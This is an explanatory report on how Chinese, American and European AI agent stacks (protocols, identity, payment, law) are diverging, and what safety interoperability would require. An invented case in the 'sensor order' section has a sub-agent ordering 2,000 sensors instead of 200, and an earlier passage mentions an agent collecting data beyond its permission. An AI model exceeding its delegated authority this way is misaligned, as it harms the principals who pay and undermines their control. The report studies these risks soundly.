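# Incompatible national AI agent systems and the safety standards they would still need to share

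## What is an agent stack, and when are two stacks incompatible?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, often with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which writes answers, an agent may search a database, fill in a form or place an order. Besides the model, it needs chips to run on, software that turns the model's output into actions, agreed message formats, a way to show whose agent it is, a means of payment, and laws that determine who is responsible for the result. Together these layers make up an agent stack.

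Companies and governments in China, the United States and Europe are building the layers differently, and the differences could grow until agents from one stack can no longer work with agents from another. This is usually called fragmentation, and it has already happened to parts of the internet. Trade between the three would presumably continue, as would fraud and accidents, so someone would still have to find out whose agent had done what and be able to stop that agent.

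### Agents and their principals

The US and Chinese governments define an agent in much the same way, so any incompatibility between their agent stacks is unlikely to come from the definition. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems or environments. China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, according to Xinhua. In the translation that Sinocism published, the guidelines list perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution as an agent's capabilities.

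The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The idea comes from the law of agency, an "ancient device for getting business done" in a phrase that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes. A delegate exercises the principal's entitlements and has none of its own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same rule to software, so that an agent wrongs the user it works for if it exceeds its permission, for instance by collecting training data for the company that made its model.

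Chains of agents complicate this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can be the user of another. The principal may then be several steps removed from the agent that acts.

### Hardware, model and runtime

Computing hardware greatly affects who can build an agent, but it has very little effect on who can exchange messages with one, because a message from a machine with Huawei chips arrives in the same form as a message from a machine with Nvidia chips. However, software tuned for one family of chips needs rework before it runs well on another, so a firm may find it hard to move a foreign agent onto its own machines and examine it there.

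The model interprets the instruction and chooses the next step, and two models can interpret the same sentence differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little for clarifying or checking meaning. Its example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts, but the protocols deliver the instruction intact with no built-in step for asking. Such misunderstandings can also happen between two agents in the same office, and they produce no error message.

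The runtime is the program around the model that feeds it instructions, keeps its memory, carries out the actions it selects and can pause for a human's approval. It contains many of the practical controls. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that businesses connecting agents to tools still depend heavily on local isolation, auditing and approval steps. Two agents with different runtimes can communicate well, but a spending limit in one runtime does not apply in the other, and the other side may not know that the limit exists.

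### From a user to a tool: MCP

An agent connects to its tools through a tool protocol. The best-known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate adapter for every pairing of model and tool, so ten models and fifty tools require 500 adapters. A common protocol reduces this to sixty connections, one for each model and one for each tool.

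Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York. The exchange, which follows the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), runs like this:

1. The assistant's client software sends a weather server a request for its list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs that the tool accepts.
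3. The model reads the list and selects the tool called "get_weather".
4. The client sends a call with that name and the input "New York".
5. The server returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy), which the client passes to the model, and the model writes the answer.

If the server uses a different protocol, the exchange fails at the start. The agent can still reason about the task but cannot use the tool.

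MCP leaves a good deal open even when everything works. Its specification says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, that word marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a client with no approval step can still comply. A request also may not reveal much about who is behind it. Since the July 2026 release, every request has carried the client's identity, but in the sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with that release, the identity is only a program's name and version, "my-app" 1.0. Any credentials are sent separately.

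### From one agent to another: A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. By design, the requesting agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

In Ghumare's running example, a planning agent needs a driving route without tolls from Mountain View to San Francisco airport, and hands the job to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with. The planner's software first fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the vendor's website that describes the agent, its skills, its connection points and how to authenticate. The software chooses the first connection type listed on the card that it supports, and sends a message containing the job. The vendor's agent normally opens a task with its own identifier and reports when the task is submitted, working, and completed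 or failed. It may also pause the task to wait for more information or authorisation. When the task is complete, the agent returns the result, called an artifact, which in this case is the route.

The vendor's agent may well have called a map service over MCP to get that route, but the planner can't see that call. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes using A2A to hand out subtasks and MCP to reach tools as the common pattern. If two stacks use different agent-to-agent protocols, each agent can still use its own tools, but neither can delegate subtasks to the other.

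### Discovery, identity, payment and law

An Agent Card helps only a client that already has the agent's address. A2A has no standard registry, so somebody has to build or buy a catalogue of agents, and others are competing to provide one. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) reports the launch of Agentic Resource Discovery, whose specification has authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. It also points out that whoever controls how services are found influences which ones are easy to find. If two stacks have separate catalogues, their agents may never find each other, even if they could work together without trouble.

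The identity layer ties an agent to its principal. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for its actions. Where two stacks differ in this layer, a credential that grants access in one is not recognized in the other.

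Payment also has its own protocols. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare lists settlement as something A2A does not provide. Google Cloud and PayPal are running payment authorisation alongside it. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed six-layer architecture, likewise separates settlement from communication. If their payment systems are incompatible, two agents can agree on a sale but be unable to complete it, or the money may arrive with a receipt that the seller's software cannot match to the order.

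Law governs all the other layers by determining who may sell what to whom, where data may go and who bears a loss. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes jurisdictions that sort AI systems into incompatible risk classes and run certification schemes without mutual recognition (an agreement to accept each other's certificates). A developer that has passed one government's tests may therefore have to start again with another.

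### Technical, legal and trust incompatibility

A difference in any of these layers can block an exchange, but the remedy depends on how it does so.

The incompatibility is technical when one side's software cannot read the other's messages. This happens even within a single protocol. For example, a client that uses version 0.3 of A2A gets an error from an agent that offers only version 1.0. The agent's operator can fix this with a routine change, adding a connection point for the older version.

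Two stacks are legally incompatible when they can read each other's messages but the law forbids the exchange. Export bans have this effect, as do rules that customer data must stay in the country. A private company can create a similar barrier through its terms of use. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines platforms that ban all automation, which shuts out an agent even when the account holder has authorised it and its software can read every page.

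In the remaining case, both sides can read the messages and the law allows the exchange, but one side does not accept the other's credentials. A valid signature on an Agent Card, for example, proves only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. Ghumare stresses that whether to do business with the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. A German supplier could confirm that the signature on a Chinese buyer's card is valid and still have no way to tell whether the key belongs to that buyer.

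A gateway is software or an institution that translates between two incompatible systems, and it handles technical incompatibility well. *Co-TAP* (2025) describes a gateway that presents an agent as an MCP resource and the agent's interface for accepting jobs as an MCP tool, so a client that doesn't support A2A can still give the agent work. According to *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), this kind of translation also reduces the number of mappings between N protocols from the order of N² to the order of N. Ten protocols would need about ten mappings, compared with 45 if each pair had its own translator.

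Translating between two stacks' formats does not make a banned export legal. A gateway can help enforce the ban, because MCP requests now carry the tool's name in a header, where the gateway can check it and block the call.

*Agentic Communication Networks* calls for translation gateways to preserve an agent's authority from one protocol to the next. A gateway can copy a statement that the agent may spend $5,000, but it cannot make the recipient trust that statement. Translation can even break the signature on an agent's card, because the signature covers the card's exact content and no longer matches once the card is rewritten in another format. The gateway's operator could sign the new version, but then the recipient has to trust the operator. If both sides do accept the operator, perhaps because they set it up together, their agreement largely solves the problem and the translation software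 contributes very little.

### Communication interoperability and safety interoperability

Communication interoperability is the ability of agents from different stacks to find each other, exchange messages and use each other's tools. Safety interoperability is the ability of each side to identify, limit, audit and stop agents from another stack, and to understand that stack's warnings. Two stacks may have one without the other.

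Two firms' agents can communicate extensively over A2A with few safeguards. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes the fields for an agent's provider and for signatures on its card optional. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the request may not succeed. Xiong and colleagues say that the opacity that makes A2A attractive to companies also makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to assign liability, and they expect serious use to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees. A2A does include some security provisions, such as specifying that a task's pause for authorisation does not itself grant permission. But it is a protocol for handing over work, and does not settle what each agent is allowed to do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes a useful distinction in which MCP covers what an agent can know, A2A covers what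 it can negotiate with other agents, and a separate authorisation rule covers what it can do.

The opposite case would be a Chinese marketplace that turns away every foreign agent and shares no task protocol with the American shopping assistants that keep trying to enter. Its operator could still read an assistant's credential, record the attempt and send the American company a warning in a format its systems can process. The company could then shut the assistant down. No business would pass between the two stacks, but operators on each side could identify the other's agents and get a rogue one stopped. The few messages that must cross have nearly fixed content (which agent, what it did, a request to stop it), so agreeing on them is a far smaller job than agreeing on a language for every task one agent might give another.

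### The sensor order

In an invented case, a firm in Shanghai tells its purchasing agent to buy 200 sensors from a supplier in the United States, which sells through its own sales agent. The purchasing agent passes the job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent orders 2,000 sensors from the sales agent, and the Shanghai firm's account pays for all of them.

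## How far have the Chinese, American and European agent ecosystems diverged?

The two agents in the sensor order could probably exchange messages today. Companies in China and the United States both use MCP, and some of the same models and runtimes are popular in both countries. The ecosystems have moved much further apart in identity and law. China has a national plan for agents and a national series of technical documents on connecting them. The United States has left the protocols to companies, and the European Union applies a general AI law with no separate category for agents. But much of the Chinese system is still optional or only planned, so the gap is easy to exaggerate.

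### China's Implementation Opinions

The Chinese guidelines of 8 May 2026 are formally titled Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

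Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the Opinions into English in full and sums up their approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Most of the 38 items direct officials to study, encourage or explore something, and none sets a fine. Half of the items describe uses for agents, from crop advice to court paperwork. The Opinions are partly a means of reaching a target the State Council set in August 2025, of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar AI products by 2027.

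For foreign agents, the registration plan matters most. The agencies intend to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", which would give agents digital identities, help them find each other and list what each can do. The platforms would also record each agent's developer, interface protocols and compliance certificates. However, the Opinions include no date or operator for the platforms, and agents do not have to register before they start work. If a later rule made registration compulsory, a foreign company would have to register its agents in the Chinese system or keep them out of the country.

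In the translated text of the Opinions, the agencies want Chinese open-source communities to make agents compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and models. This is milder than an order to build agents on Chinese chips and software, and an open-source chip need not be Chinese. RISC-V, the best-known open processor design, began at the University of California, Berkeley.

Still, the government clearly regards agents as strategic. Geopolitechs concludes that China does not want its next AI infrastructure to depend entirely on foreign technology. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, officials blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

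How strictly officials regulate an agent will depend on its use. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may work and can demand filings, tests and recalls. Office and entertainment agents will mostly face self-assessment and platform rules. The agencies also want mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. They distinguish decisions that only a user may make from those an agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make without it.

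Some items would work against separation. The agencies want China to take an active part in writing international standards, and they want to help Chinese companies adapt their agents to foreign laws and customs. The government would have little reason to do either if it planned to keep Chinese agents separate from the rest of the world.

### The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026

On 22 May, two weeks after the Opinions, China's market regulator and its standards agency published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of technical documents on connecting agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes the parts as follows:

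1. **Overall architecture.** This part divides the system into five domains, covering users, agents, identity services, connection services (discovery and message routing) and access to tools.
2. **Identity codes.** It covers how providers encode, assign and manage a unique code for each agent.
3. **Identity management.** An agent registers, receives an account and credentials, and later uses them to authenticate itself.
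4. **Capability description.** Developers describe what an agent can do, then register, publish and update the description. A2A's Agent Card does a similar job.
5. **Discovery.** This part sets out how one agent finds another.
6. **Interaction.** Agents may deal with each other in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of the two.
7. **Tool invocation.** It specifies the architecture, steps and data formats for using external tools, which is roughly the ground that MCP covers.

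The ministry justifies a new series by arguing that MCP and A2A have not won general acceptance and do not fully meet the industry's needs. It does not specify those needs, but the table of contents suggests they include identity, which two of the seven parts cover, and discovery, which another covers. The Western protocols leave both areas largely open.

Suppose the Shanghai firm followed the whole series. A registration provider would first verify the purchasing agent, open an account for it and issue a code and credentials. The firm would publish a description of the agent, and the agent would search for a supplier through a discovery service. The two agents would then have to authenticate each other before discussing sensors. The American sales agent would have no Chinese credential, so the process would stop there, even if both agents used the same message format, unless the Chinese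 side accepted some foreign substitute.

Chinese reports disagree about whether the series has seven documents or eight. Ma's article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, gives eight. That number probably comes from the official notice of 22 May. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new regulations, reproduces the notice's title, which announces the approval of eight documents but names only Part 1, so the other seven may not all belong to the series.

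The ministry lists seven parts. The market regulator gave the same number at a June press conference, according to SMM's *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026), and Ma's own list of subjects has seven entries. So the series has seven parts, and the eighth document is presumably a separate one that the agencies approved at the same time.

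### What "guidance" means for a company

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is binding. Companies must meet standards marked GB and may choose whether to adopt those marked GB/T. GB/Z marks a guidance document, which typically covers technology that is still changing. A developer, Chinese or foreign, therefore breaks no law by ignoring all seven parts of GB/Z 185.

Guidance can still become hard to avoid. A state-owned company could write the series into its purchasing contracts, or a large platform could admit only agents that follow it.

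China is also preparing a compulsory standard for agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists basic security requirements for the use of agents first among 29 mandatory standards to be drafted, most of which cover products such as saws, pumps and hedge trimmers. The drafters have 18 months from 27 June 2026, so the standard is due by the end of 2027.

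They include China Mobile, the national internet emergency centre and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which also led the work on GB/Z 185. The institute may well reuse some of that work, but the order does not settle whether the mandatory standard will refer to the guidance series. The order also provides for an English version, so foreign companies should at least be able to read the requirements.

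On 1 July, China's information security standards committee issued separate security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*.

### The Agent Interconnection Protocol and its pilots

The Opinions also tell officials to promote the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). It is not entirely clear how AIP relates to GB/Z 185. Sinocism's translation presents AIP as a particular protocol and an example of the national and industry standards to be promoted, while Geopolitechs' uses the abbreviation for agent interoperability protocols in general.

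Ma's account suggests that the protocol and the series grew out of one effort. In 2025 the standards institute and more than 80 other organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. That December, 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, became the first to pilot AIP. The business software company Inspur, another pilot participant, told Ma that it had since shown that the standards were feasible in real business settings. Inspur helped to write the standards, so its claim is weak evidence on its own.

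Officials are also promoting the series abroad. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported in July that an English translation was out, that Russian and Arabic versions would follow, and that China hopes Southeast Asia, among other regions, will adopt the standards. At home, providers had issued just over 2,000 identity codes. That is enough for a pilot, but most Chinese agents still have no code.

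### The United States: company protocols and an old contract law

MCP and A2A no longer belong to the companies that created them. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new branch of the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board controls the budget and admits members and projects, but MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the specification.

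According to Geopolitechs, the Linux Foundation's agent association welcomes Chinese participation, and Huawei recently joined as a Gold Member alongside Lenovo. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, but a 2022 Commerce Department rule allows American companies to share some technology with blacklisted firms for writing standards. Membership does not oblige Huawei to use MCP, and the company also helped to draft GB/Z 185.

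The US government's own contribution is modest. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's early work consisted mostly of asking questions. It asked the public in January how to secure agents, and in February it released a concept paper proposing a demonstration project on agent identity and authorisation. The paper listed MCP and OAuth (a common system for granting software access to an account) among the technologies to consider. American developers therefore have no government-written protocol to adopt, and NIST's guidance does not bind private companies.

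No US federal statute deals specifically with AI agents, but the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 comes close. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that initiates or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, a contract is not invalid solely because such a program made it, so long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

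If US law governed the sensor order, the Shanghai firm could not escape the order just because software had placed it. The firm could still argue that a sub-agent's mistake was not attributable to it. The Act leaves that question to other law, mostly state contract and agency law. Federal agencies can also apply general rules, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that sell agents.

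### Europe: a general AI law with gaps for agents

The EU's AI Act covers agents because it defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that works with some autonomy and makes decisions affecting its surroundings. It also applies to companies outside the EU, including Chinese and American ones, if people use their systems' output in the EU. A provider's obligations depend mainly on the agent's purpose and the model it runs on.

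Several of the Act's duties apply now. Nobody may sell an agent for a prohibited purpose, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. One of the criteria for identifying these most powerful models is which tools a model can use, which is about as close as the Act comes to describing an agent. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

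The more demanding duties come later. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to allow a human to intervene or stop them, and their providers must report serious incidents. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *The National Law Review*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

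An agent that screens job applicants will have to meet these requirements, but one that buys sensors for a factory generally will not, even if it can spend large sums.

The Act also has few rules for interactions between agents. The duty to disclose an AI system protects natural persons, so a German sales agent need not tell a Chinese purchasing agent that it is software. The Act does not require a unique identifier for each running agent or specify how one company's agent should prove its authority to another's. China's series covers these points but, unlike the Act, is voluntary.

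Europe hardly has a separate agent software stack. The German company SAP was a founding member of the Linux Foundation's A2A project, and the French AI company Mistral supports MCP in its assistant. European and American agents therefore differ mostly in the legal duties of the people who sell and use them.

### Agent work at the IETF and W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic standards, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes those for the web. Both have Chinese and American participants and have started work on agents.

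Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. Jonathan Rosenberg of the software company Five9 and Cullen Jennings of Cisco submitted a framework for agent protocols in 2025, and engineers from Huawei and China Mobile have submitted proposals for networks of agents. A draft has no official standing until the IETF adopts and approves it, so the number of drafts is better evidence of interest than of agreement. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is further along with a narrower project, a way for automated software to sign its requests to websites. Engineers from the American company Cloudflare are prominent in that work.

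The remit of W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group overlaps heavily with GB/Z 185. The group's *Project Progress*, a presentation in Chinese and English, lists a protocol for agents to find each other and negotiate roles, a shared identity and authorisation model, and a standard format for describing agents. But a community group cannot issue a W3C standard, so a formal working group would have to take up its proposals for them to become one.

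Some Chinese engineers would prefer a common system. In *AI智能体与6G通信*, a presentation from a China Mobile subsidiary, Xu calls for the IETF and W3C to write a single framework with the international bodies for mobile networks and telecommunications and China's communications standards association. Xu expects an internet of agents to take off with 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. China Mobile has an interest in that happening, but as a company that sells connections, it would also gain little from agents that cannot connect.

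### Agents inside platforms and agents sent out

Chinese agents also tend to reach users differently from American ones, often by working inside a platform where the user already shops, sends messages and pays. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its own shopping, travel, map and payment services, so users could order food without leaving the app. Tencent's WeChat has a similar advantage, because millions of businesses already run small programs inside it. The platform's owner decides which agents can use those services and doesn't need to publish a protocol for outsiders.

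American assistants more often use other companies' services. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet browser can click through another company's website much as a person would. This requires no agreement between the companies, but the website's owner may object. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's shopping in customers' Amazon accounts, and complained that the agent did not identify itself.

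The Chinese and American approaches overlap. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tried the American approach in December 2025 with a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps. WeChat then logged some users out, and within days ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. American companies also build agents inside their own platforms, as Google does with Gmail and its calendar. In both countries, a platform's owner may shut out a domestic rival's agent as firmly as a foreign one, so some of the apparent national fragmentation is ordinary competition between companies.

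The Chinese government wants Chinese platforms to be more open to each other. In Geopolitechs' translation, the Opinions encourage agents that carry out tasks across apps and devices, fair platform rules, and joint ecosystems between app companies and device makers. If this succeeded, Chinese agents would connect more easily with one another, but foreign agents would benefit only if they could get the same access.

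### Software that all three markets share

OpenClaw is probably the best evidence that the three ecosystems still overlap. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the open-source runtime in November 2025. People run it on their own computers, give it instructions through a messaging app and choose which model it uses. It became popular in the United States early in 2026, and Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. In March people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it, and Tencent soon made it available through WeChat.

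Chinese institutions were less keen. That same month, the national association for internet finance warned about OpenClaw's security in its industry, according to a headline in National Business Daily. But the warning was about safe use in finance, which is a much weaker measure than a ban on foreign software.

A shared runtime does not give two agents a reason to trust each other. A copy of OpenClaw in Shanghai runs the same code as one in Chicago, but neither can tell from this whom the other represents. Their owners may also have chosen different models and set different limits.

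Models also move between China and the United States, mostly out of China. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the models on their own machines, and an American agent may well use one. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American company Cursor built a coding model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chinese companies cannot openly buy access to the leading American models, because OpenAI does not offer its services in China and Anthropic refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership.

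Chinese companies have also adopted MCP. Baidu offered its map service through the protocol in 2025, and Alipay used it to let agents create payments and check whether they had gone through. These launches came before GB/Z 185, so they don't show whether Chinese companies will switch to its Part 7 for their tools. Companies have a reason not to hurry, because keeping a working MCP connection costs nothing and the Chinese alternative is optional.

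### Layer by layer

In the table, "shared" means China, the United States and Europe use the same technology. "Bridgeable" means the ecosystems use different technology but software could translate between them. "Separate" means translation would not be enough, because one side would also have to accept the other's authority, law or business terms. The marks describe the end of 2026 and could change quickly, particularly if China makes registration compulsory.

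| Layer | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Bridgeable | US export controls limit which chips China can buy. Developers can move a model between Nvidia and Huawei chips, but have to rework the software. |
| Model | Shared | American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The leading closed American models are not openly on sale in China. |
| Runtime | Shared | People in both China and the United States run OpenClaw, and Tencent connected it to WeChat. |
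| Tool protocol | Shared | Baidu and Alipay offer services through MCP, as do American and European companies. Part 7 of GB/Z 185 is an optional alternative. |
| Agent-to-agent protocol | Bridgeable | A2A and Part 6 of GB/Z 185 do similar work. A gateway looks feasible, but a demonstration between these two would be stronger evidence. |
| Discovery | Bridgeable | A client could search several catalogues. China is only exploring registration platforms, according to Geopolitechs, and A2A has no standard registry. |
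| Identity | Separate | Under GB/Z 185, registration providers issue codes and credentials, as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology explains. The United States and Europe have no matching system, and no agreement makes either side accept the other's credentials. |
| Payment | Bridgeable | Alipay accepts requests through MCP, while Google and PayPal are developing their own payment authorisation. Money already crosses the border by ordinary means, but proof of an agent's authority to spend it may not. |
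| Access to platforms | Separate | WeChat and Amazon have both resisted other companies' agents. The division is often between companies in the same country. |
| Law | Separate | China has optional guidance and has ordered a mandatory standard (Standardization Administration of China). The EU has a binding general law with postponed high-risk duties, and the United States relies on older laws. |

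## How could agent ecosystems split the way the internet did?

Only parts of the internet have split. A person in Moscow cannot open Instagram without special software, but their computer uses the same address system and basic protocol as one in Chicago. People use "fragmentation" to describe both the parts that have split and the parts that might, so these two meanings need to be separated before the word is useful for discussing agents.

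### What "the internet split" means

The World Economic Forum paper *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) lists 28 examples of fragmentation and sorts them into three types.

Technical fragmentation occurs when conditions in the underlying infrastructure keep systems from fully exchanging data or keep the internet from working the same way everywhere. One example is the slow move from IPv4 to IPv6 internet addresses, because a machine with only one kind cannot directly reach a machine with only the other. Governmental fragmentation comes from policies that limit how people can use the internet to create, distribute or get information, such as website blocks and rules that data must stay in the country. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices that have the same effect, such as closed platforms and videos that play only in certain countries.

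The technical cases mostly divide the internet itself, while the other two types mostly divide what people can do on it. Some of the 28 examples are welcome, such as the firewalls companies install to keep parts of the internet out. Drake (2017) later stressed that fragmentation is a matter of degree.

Mueller's *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* argues that what people call fragmentation is mostly "alignment", in which states try to fit a global network to their borders by filtering content, keeping data at home and favouring local suppliers. The internet is a federation of self-governing networks that have always chosen whom to connect with and what traffic to accept. They all use the same protocols, and Mueller expects that to continue, because a network is worth more to each user the more people it reaches, and anyone who left would lose most of that value.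 Attempts by Iran, Russia and China to build national internets have not broken this technical core.

In *Internet Fragmentation Exists*, Mueller thinks alignment destroys a great deal of value. *Internet fragmentation: why it matters for Europe* goes further and describes fragmentation as a reality to which Europe's own digital sovereignty laws contribute. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, but Mueller's prediction about the technical core is substantive, and the history of attempts to divide the internet mostly supports it.

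### A rival national standard: WAPI

In 2003 China tried to replace the security part of Wi-Fi. Its complaint was reasonable, because Wi-Fi's original encryption used short keys that everyone on a network shared, and attackers could easily break it. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) describes how a group that China's information ministry had formed in 2001, with Huawei and Lenovo among its members, wrote an alternative, also called WAPI. In November 2003 the government announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China without it. The government also treated the algorithm as a national secret and let only eleven Chinese companies use it, so a foreign manufacturer needed a deal with one of them, which might well be a competitor.

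The government soon extended the deadline to June 2004, but foreign companies refused to comply. Intel said it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and the chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. Three senior US officials, including the secretary of state, wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers. China had few substitutes for the foreign products. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had certified WAPI equipment by April, and according to two ministry officials, its access points were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi. That month China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some limits on high-tech exports to China and to support its bid for "market economy status" in the World Trade Organization.

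China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve WAPI as a world standard. In the March 2006 votes, 8 of 30 countries supported it, while 24 of 31 supported 802.11i, an improved security standard for Wi-Fi. More than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i, and some members worried that WAPI's secret algorithm might contain a backdoor for eavesdroppers. China called the process unfair and had some grounds for suspicion, because three of its five delegates to an earlier meeting in Florida had been unable to get US visas.

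The requirement returned in a milder form in 2009, when regulators began to approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. Peng reported in *Imitation Innovation Irritation* that Apple therefore removed Wi-Fi from the first iPhones officially sold in China, and that some buyers went to the grey market for iPhones that had it. CIO Australia reported that an Apple phone with WAPI passed an early regulatory step in 2010, and noted that one device can support both methods. Adding WAPI took only a software update, a Motorola researcher told Peng, but few people used it even in China.

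WAPI failed to replace the existing standard because that standard already had hundreds of millions of users and China depended on the companies it was trying to coerce. WAPI survived as an extra feature because supporting both standards was cheap.

For agents, the nearest counterpart would be a compulsory version of GB/Z 185, perhaps through the mandatory security standard that China has ordered by the end of 2027. If the requirement covered only message formats, the result would probably resemble the WAPI phone. Developers would support both MCP and the Chinese format, with only minor inconvenience.

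Compulsory registration could work out differently. A foreign developer that needed an identity code from a Chinese provider would depend on that provider much as a foreign chipmaker once depended on the eleven licence-holders. China's bargaining position is also far better than in 2004, because Chinese customers would still have capable Chinese models and agents if American companies boycotted the Chinese market.

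### State filtering and localisation

China's Great Firewall filters internet traffic mainly where Chinese networks meet foreign ones. Since 1996 the government has required international traffic to pass through approved gateways, where equipment can block addresses, return false addresses for websites or break off connections. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, two years before WeChat launched. The timing probably explains much of the filter's success, because most Chinese people never came to rely on the foreign services socially or for work and so had little to lose.

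Russia started later, when it already had thousands of private internet providers and tens of millions of people using foreign services. It tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 and failed. A 2019 law gave the government better tools by requiring providers to install state-controlled equipment that inspects traffic and can block, slow or redirect it, as Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) explains. ACF, a Russian opposition group, contrasts this distributed but centrally managed system with China's reliance on a single choke point. Russia also created a national version of the domain-name system, the internet's address book, and its own website certificates.

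The restrictions have tightened in 2026. In February at least 13 sites, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from the national address book, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026), so people who rely on it are told those sites do not exist. Jamestown's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* reports 368 blacklisted domains. Mobile shutdowns are also common. Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reports that Amnezia, a company that provides software for getting around the blocks, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October.

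During a mobile internet shutdown, only approved services work. In 2025 the filtering software could already block everything outside an approved list, but experts told Human Rights Watch that the authorities were not using that function. By November 2026 the digital ministry's list of services that work during shutdowns had more than 900 entries, including the search company Yandex and the state services portal. Kommersant quoted the minister, Maksut Shadaev, as saying that the list could not grow forever because mobile operators face technical limits.

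Even so, Russia has not left the internet. In February 2026 Telegram had 95.7 million monthly users there, compared with 77.5 million for MAX, the government-promoted messenger. People get by through constantly switching between apps, connections and devices, in effect acting as their own gateways. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises her location, to reach friends on WhatsApp. She turns it off to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website rejects VPN users, and then picks up a second phone to check messages from clients.

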